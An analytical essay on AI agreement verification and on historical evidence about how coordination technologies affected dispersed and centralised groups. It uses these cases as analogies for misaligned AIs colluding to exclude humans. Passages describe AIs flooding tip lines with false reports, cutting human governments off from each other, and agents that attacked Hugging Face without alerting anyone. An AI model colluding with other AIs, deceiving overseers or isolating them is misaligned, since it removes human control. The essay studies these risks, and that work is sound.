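Two detailed proposals show how much verification a serious AI agreement would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development, possibly for decades.

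The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

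Governments would therefore have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what they are doing. Scher and colleagues don't think remote checks are enough. These methods are still at an early stage, and an owner whose chips are in an unknown location could refuse to install the monitoring software. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access.

The treaty also has to restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability level by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, so developers could train it without monitoring. A sudden breakthrough could make this happen sooner, with little warning.

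Cameras and network taps can't detect whether a scientist has had a forbidden idea, so the proposal relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which makes this easier. These methods could plausibly uncover a large secret laboratory, but they are much less likely to uncover a few researchers working on paper or small computers.

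### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a less restrictive agreement in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that the United States and China would declare their computing power and temporarily stop all new training. They would later resume training but require every leading developer to publish its research methods, though not its model weights.

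Publishing the research reduces the conflict between checking and secrecy, because inspectors can't steal research that is already public. But Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledges in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, although the deal would protect its lead in computing power. AI companies would probably object, since their methods are among their most valuable secrets.

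Plan A needs governments to account for nearly all the computing power that matters. It estimates that about 99% of this is in large data centres that countries could declare (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, money is not the main obstacle.

The remaining 1% could still support a secret project. Kokotajlo's team imagined one under a Chinese hydroelectric power station, using smuggled chips, and concluded that it would progress too slowly to overtake the open projects. Kokotajlo argues that if a tiny hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects, with far more chips, could get there in a few months. Having no agreement would then be even more worrying.

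This argument is strongest for short periods. If the open projects stop for many years, a hidden project can catch up, and the published research would help it do so. Kokotajlo accepts that such a project could achieve a great deal over decades. *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

Smuggling creates another problem. China might sincerely want an agreement and still be unable to tell the United States where all its chips are, because it can't find the smuggled ones. American officials would have good reason to suspect a secret project, and no privacy tool could reassure them, because there would be no records of those chips to check.

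### What inspectors could check now

The two proposals need many of the same checks, but they treat research in opposite ways. The table compares the proposals with the methods available in 2026.

| What governments need to know | Scher and colleagues' treaty | Plan A | Methods available |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at declared sites | Needed to enforce monitoring | Needed for each country's declaration | Inspectors can visit, count chips and install cameras |
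| Whether chips are training a model | Needed to enforce the limits | Needed during the pause | Physical access, plus pilots of automatic tools |
| Whether hidden data centres exist | Needed because even small sites count | Needed to keep secret projects small | Intelligence, power records and whistleblowers |
| What researchers are doing | Needed to enforce a ban on some research | Needed to check that developers publish everything | Interviews, audits and whistleblowers |

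Counting chips is the easiest check to start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that international inspectors could begin counting immediately if countries let them into their data centres. Harack and colleagues distinguish agreements that governments could verify with existing hardware from those that would first take years of investment.

Parties to an early agreement would therefore have to accept either intrusive inspections or considerable doubt about compliance. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the most helpful tools would be those that allow thorough checking with little loss of secrecy, but these are still at the pilot stage. If they succeed, they could cut human coordination losses by 40%, but current evidence doesn't justify counting on that.

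Even finished tools would not make an agreement enforce itself. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that governments would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but it can't give either country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology and leaders change. Plan A is meant to give them a reason by putting their new computing capacity at risk, for example by having each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them.

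### Costs that remain

Conflicting aims are the hardest problem for any tool to reduce, since better information removes only some of the causes of conflict that Fearon identified. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believe time is on their side, while Americans may see no reason to stop when they are ahead. If conflicting aims account for 20 of the 50 percentage points that humans lose in the original example, even tools that eliminated every other loss would leave a cohesion gap of 15 points.

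Domestic politics can also undo an agreement that suits both countries. During the nuclear test ban negotiations, Daley notes, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The danger was real, but opponents could always demand more certainty than any instrument provided. Elections add to the risk. If an agreement has an 80% chance of surviving each change of government, it has about a 51% chance of surviving three. A unified AI has no elections, and the cohesion gap widens again whenever a human agreement collapses.

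Slow adoption by humans keeps the cohesion gap wide even when the tools work. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI developers may not have that long, and the businesses likely to adopt coordination tools first are not the ones that most need to trust each other. Suppose a tool cuts losses by 40%, and the AIs adopt it fully while humans use it for only half of their resources. The gap then falls from 45 points to 37, and humans end up with 48% of the influence. If humans also adopted the tool fully, the gap would fall to 27 points and they would have 52%.

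## What earlier coordination technologies did for dispersed and centralised groups

AI auditors and mediators are new, but mobile phones and computers have already made cooperation easier, and researchers have studied who gained from them. Both technologies reached dispersed groups, whose members have no common boss, as well as centralised ones such as armies and large companies. If easier coordination favours whichever side struggles more to coordinate, the dispersed groups should have gained more.

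### Mobile phones and violence in Africa

A rebel movement has to persuade people to risk their lives, even though everyone who dislikes the government gains if it falls, whether or not they fought. Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) argue in *Technology and Collective Action* that mobile phones make this easier because commanders can stay in touch with distant units, check what they are doing and time their attacks. Before mobile phones, governments probably had much better communications than rebels, so phones would also have narrowed the gap. This is close to the argument that coordination technology would help humans more than unified AIs.

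Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares, each about 55 kilometres across, and compared phone coverage in 2007 with deadly organised violence in 2008. Only 3.3% of the squares had any such violence that year. A typical square without coverage had about a 1% chance of it. Coverage raised that chance by about half a percentage point in their basic model and by one to three points in others, after they allowed for factors such as population, income and earlier conflict. When they followed the same squares over three years, they also found an increase of about one point.

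Phone companies don't choose sites at random, so Pierskalla and Hollenbach also looked only at differences in coverage that came from how well each country regulated its markets. This gave an increase of 18–29 points, which is hard to believe when so few squares had any violence. Good regulation may well also be related to violence in ways other than through phone coverage.

A more basic problem is that the data came largely from news reports. Suppose an area with phones and an area without them each have 100 attacks. If journalists hear about 60 attacks in the first area and 40 in the second, phones will seem to increase violence by half.

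In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) checked for reporting bias in Afghanistan using military records of almost all insurgent attacks. Attacks in places with phone coverage were more likely to appear in the international news. Phones seemed to increase violence when Weidmann counted only the attacks in the news, but the effect disappeared in the full military records. In the African data, Weidmann found that the effect of phones shrank as attacks became more severe. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, because journalists usually hear about a massacre even where there is no phone signal.

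Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* that they found no strong evidence that reporting bias explained their whole result. Their original study had also found a weaker effect far from capital cities, where phones should make the most difference to reporting. Phones may therefore have helped African rebels, but probably by less than the original estimates suggest.

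### Tip-offs and phone tracking in Iraq

Phones seem to have had the opposite effect in Iraq. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) studied the spread of the country's mobile network between 2004 and 2009. They avoided much of the problem with news reports by using military records of about 169,000 attacks.

Shapiro and Weidmann found that violence fell around new phone towers that brought a signal to places with little or none, by about 40% of the average level in those areas, but not around towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. If companies had simply built towers in places that were about to become safer, violence should have fallen around both kinds. Each tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000, so this was a cheap way to reduce violence. The effect across whole districts was smaller and less certain. Adding about two towers to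 a district reduced attacks by about 10% in the following month, and this faded after about two months.

The insurgents had expected phones to help them. They could use phones to set off bombs. They spared the mobile network while attacking water and electricity supplies, and threatened phone companies that were slow to put up masts. The Taliban in Afghanistan took the opposite view and ordered companies to switch off their towers at night, so that villagers could not call the army. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, suggest that these differences arise because phones help both rebels and their opponents, and either effect can be larger.

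Tracking phones and listening to calls helped the Iraqi government and its American allies find and kill senior insurgents, including Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Phones also made it safer for civilians to report insurgents, because they could call a tip line from home or send a text message instead of risking a meeting with a soldier in the street.

Shapiro and Weidmann could not see the secret intelligence records, so they looked for indirect signs of whether phone tracking or tip-offs mattered more. Tracking a senior insurgent should reduce attacks wherever that person operates, which may be far from the tower that picked up the call. Tip-offs should have a stronger effect close to the tower, because people report what their neighbours are doing. The local drop in violence therefore suggests that tip-offs mattered a great deal. The effect was also strongest in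 Sunni areas, where the army probably found it hardest to recruit informants in person.

Insurgents tried to make the tip lines useless with false calls. *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence* examines a line run by British forces in Basra that on some days received about 1,200 false calls for every five real tips. The real tips still appear to have reduced some kinds of violence. A misaligned AI could produce false reports much more easily than insurgents could, so anyone who wanted humans or AIs to report on it would need a way to check who was calling.

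Pierskalla and Hollenbach think Iraq differed from much of Africa because American and Iraqi forces could monitor phones and act on what they learned, while many African governments could not. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it directly. If it is right, a communication tool's effect depends on what each side can do with the information, as well as on how divided each side is.

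The Iraqi result was also only partly a victory for the centralised side, because phones helped civilians, who were more dispersed than the insurgents. Many civilians opposed the insurgency but were unwilling to fight it, and phones let them act against it without having to organise or trust one another. Similar tools could help a human coalition by letting individual employees or officials report a secret AI project, even if their governments had not agreed on anything.

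### Protests and who controls the network

Protesters also need to know whether others will join them, since a large crowd is safer and more likely to succeed. Manacorda and Tesei (2019), in *Liberation Technology*, studied phones and protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012. They used lightning as a source of differences in coverage that had nothing to do with politics. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in areas with frequent storms.

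Manacorda and Tesei found that phones increased protest in Africa only when the economy was doing badly. When annual economic growth fell by four percentage points, protests per person rose 8–23% more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. Phones had no effect on average over the whole period, because most economies were growing. Surveys that asked people whether they had protested showed a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that phones merely helped journalists find out about protests.

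In the surveys, people were more likely to protest when the economy was weak or when more of their fellow citizens were protesting, and people with phones seemed to respond more strongly to both. Manacorda and Tesei attribute this to phones giving people better information about the economy and making it easier to coordinate with others.

Coordination can make a small change in protest much larger. By one estimate, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people protesting makes each person about 6.5 points more likely to protest. Taken literally, this means that if bad news directly persuades another 1% of the population to protest, a further 0.65% will join them, then another 0.42%, and so on, until the total increase is almost 3% of the population.

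However, the government often controls the network that protesters depend on. During the protests of early 2011, Egypt's government shut down all mobile phone service to stop the crowds from growing. Manacorda and Tesei point out that governments can also use phones for surveillance and propaganda, which central control of the equipment makes easier. Still, they found the largest effects in undemocratic countries and in places where the state controlled traditional media, possibly because people there had few other ways to learn what was happening.

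A misaligned AI intermediary could similarly cut human governments off from each other when they were about to act against it. The governments would need another way to communicate, even if it were much slower.

### Why computers can make companies smaller or larger

Companies offer a different test, because the same work can be done within one large company or between many small ones. Coase's reasoning implies that companies should shrink when dealing with each other gets cheaper, and grow when management gets cheaper. He noted in 1937 that most inventions change both costs, and gave the telephone as an example.

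Suppose a part costs $100 to produce, whoever makes it. Managing the work in-house adds $10, while finding a supplier, agreeing a contract and checking the goods adds $12. The company therefore makes the part itself, but new technology could make buying it cheaper.

| Effect of the technology | Cost of making | Cost of buying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $110 | $112 | Make |
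| Halves the cost of dealing with suppliers | $110 | $106 | Buy |
| Halves the cost of managing in-house | $105 | $112 | Make |
| Halves both costs | $105 | $106 | Make |

If the technology halves the coordination costs of both buying and making a part, buying becomes more competitive because its coordination cost was higher to begin with, but making the part is still cheaper. Similarly, some tools in the simple model of influence narrowed the cohesion gap, but humans still trailed the AI agents.

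*Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 1994) found that companies became smaller on average in American industries that invested in information technology, with the largest decreases two to three years after the investment. *The Impact of Information Technology on the Organization of Economic Activity* (Clemons, Reddi and Row, 1993) had offered a reason to expect this. Companies that worked closely with a supplier had risked the supplier taking advantage of them. Information technology could make such cooperation cheaper without increasing that risk, partly through better monitoring, so companies would buy more from outside suppliers.

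Later research supports the idea that computers help companies work with outsiders. *Information Technology and Firm Boundaries* followed 549 large companies for eight years and found that those using more information technology carried out fewer stages of production themselves but spread into slightly more lines of business. Forman and McElheran (2013) studied about 2,500 American factories after the commercial internet arrived and found that those using it to coordinate with outside partners sent a smaller share of their output to other plants in the same company.

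Whether information technology helps markets or organisations also depends on the type of technology. Gong, Nault and Cheng (2021), in *The Different Effects of Hardware and Software on Production Interdependence*, found that between 1998 and 2016 American manufacturers that invested in software bought more from suppliers, while investment in hardware favoured in-house production.

Computers can also help large companies grow. In *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024) estimate that falling computer prices explain much of the increase in market concentration in France. In an earlier version, they suggest that computers are especially useful to large companies because they help overcome the organisational problems that limit growth.

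These findings are compatible, because a company can do fewer kinds of work and still control more of its market. A supermarket chain might hire other companies to deliver its goods while using one computer system to run a thousand shops. Counting how much the chain buys from other companies would make it look less centralised, even though it probably has more power over its smaller competitors.

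### Wei Dai on AI and economies of scale

Dai claims in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI could run much larger organisations. This claim depends on how coordination costs grow. With human employees, these costs grow faster than the company does, so at some size further growth stops being worthwhile.

A simple example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each worker produces one unit a year, but a company with *n* workers loses *n*²/2,000 units to coordination problems. Its net output is

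*n* − *n*²/2,000

Net output is highest at 1,000 workers, when the company produces 1,000 units and loses half of them. If AI cut the losses at any given size by 90%, the best size would rise to 10,000 workers. The company would be ten times larger but would still lose half of what it produced. Measuring only the share of output an organisation loses could therefore miss most of what it gains from easier coordination.

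Dai usefully points out that centralised organisations also have much to gain from AI. Today's governments and companies have many internal costs, so AI could help them grow at the expense of smaller rivals. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* extends this argument to countries, suggesting that a country run by AIs that obey one leader or a small, close-knit group could outcompete countries that refuse to organise themselves this way.

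Other countries might copy the method, so no single country would have to dominate, and the world might end up with a few tightly organised blocs. In one respect this would help humans compete with misaligned AI, because Christiano's argument only requires cooperation within each human group. Four blocs would also need agreement between only six pairs of governments, compared with 190 pairs for 20 separate countries. But if the AIs were misaligned, the leaders of these blocs could lose their influence along with everyone else.

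### How European rivals divided up Africa

The European colonial powers competed constantly and sometimes fought each other, yet they divided much of the world between them. They are a common comparison for AIs that make deals with each other and exclude humans. One version of the analogy imagines a Native American who expects to be safe under the laws that keep the peace among Europeans. It illustrates that the strong can have rules for dealing with each other that don't protect anyone else.

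Fourteen states took part in the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, but no African ruler did. The states agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers. They also agreed that a state claiming new territory on the African coast should notify the others and establish real authority there.

European states settled most of Africa's borders in separate treaties before and after the Berlin Conference, although popular accounts sometimes suggest that the delegates drew the map there. The conference was closer to a coordination tool, since it set common rules that made it easier for rivals to see and recognise each other's claims. By 1914 Europeans controlled almost the whole continent.

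This supports the analogy because a few rules and a series of limited bargains were enough for the European powers to exclude Africans from decisions about their own land. They did this without sharing a goal, trusting each other much, or merging in the way Dai expects AIs to. AIs with different goals might be able to exclude humans in the same way.

The European agreements were also fragile. King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled the Congo as a private possession, broke the promise of free trade there by claiming its rubber and ivory. The Berlin agreement included provisions for keeping the Congo basin neutral in wartime, but European powers fought there during the First World War. Weak enforcement eventually hurt the Europeans but did little to help the Africans they had already conquered.

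Rivalry between powerful states can sometimes help their targets, as it did in Ethiopia. In 1889 Ethiopia signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian text required Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. Italy told the other powers that Ethiopia was now its protectorate. Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim, bought modern weapons from European suppliers and brought together armies from across the country. They defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence later that year. Menelik succeeded because Ethiopians fought together and some Europeans were willing to arm them. Humans would have a similar opportunity only if they could stay united and find AIs willing to help them.

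The analogy has limits even where its history is accurate. Europeans also had better weapons and much more industry, so they might have conquered most of Africa without agreeing among themselves. Their factories and shipyards were in Europe, out of reach of the people they were colonising. Misaligned AIs, by contrast, would at first depend on data centres and power stations that humans control, which would give humans leverage that African rulers did not have.

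### When the centralised side consists of people

The armies, companies and empires in these cases all had coordination problems of their own, so they are imperfect stand-ins for a unified AI. In the simple model, removing coordination problems would increase usable resources by two-thirds for a side that loses 40% of its resources to them, but by about 5% for a unified AI. The growth of large French companies is therefore better evidence about AIs that start out divided, or about human organisations that replace their staff with AI. It does not show that a unified AI would gain much from similar tools.

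The Iraqi case is more relevant to a unified AI, because the army gained mainly from cheap, private phone contact with people who lived among its enemies, not from coordinating its own soldiers. A unified AI could use the same kind of contact to recruit informants inside a human coalition, even if it had no internal divisions.

Humans could try to recruit informants among AIs, but the Iraqi tip lines worked because many civilians already disliked the insurgents. None of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alert a human, though nobody had given them a tip line or a reward for using one. If some AIs disagreed with the others, a safe way to report the others might be as valuable to humans as the tip lines were to the army in Iraq.
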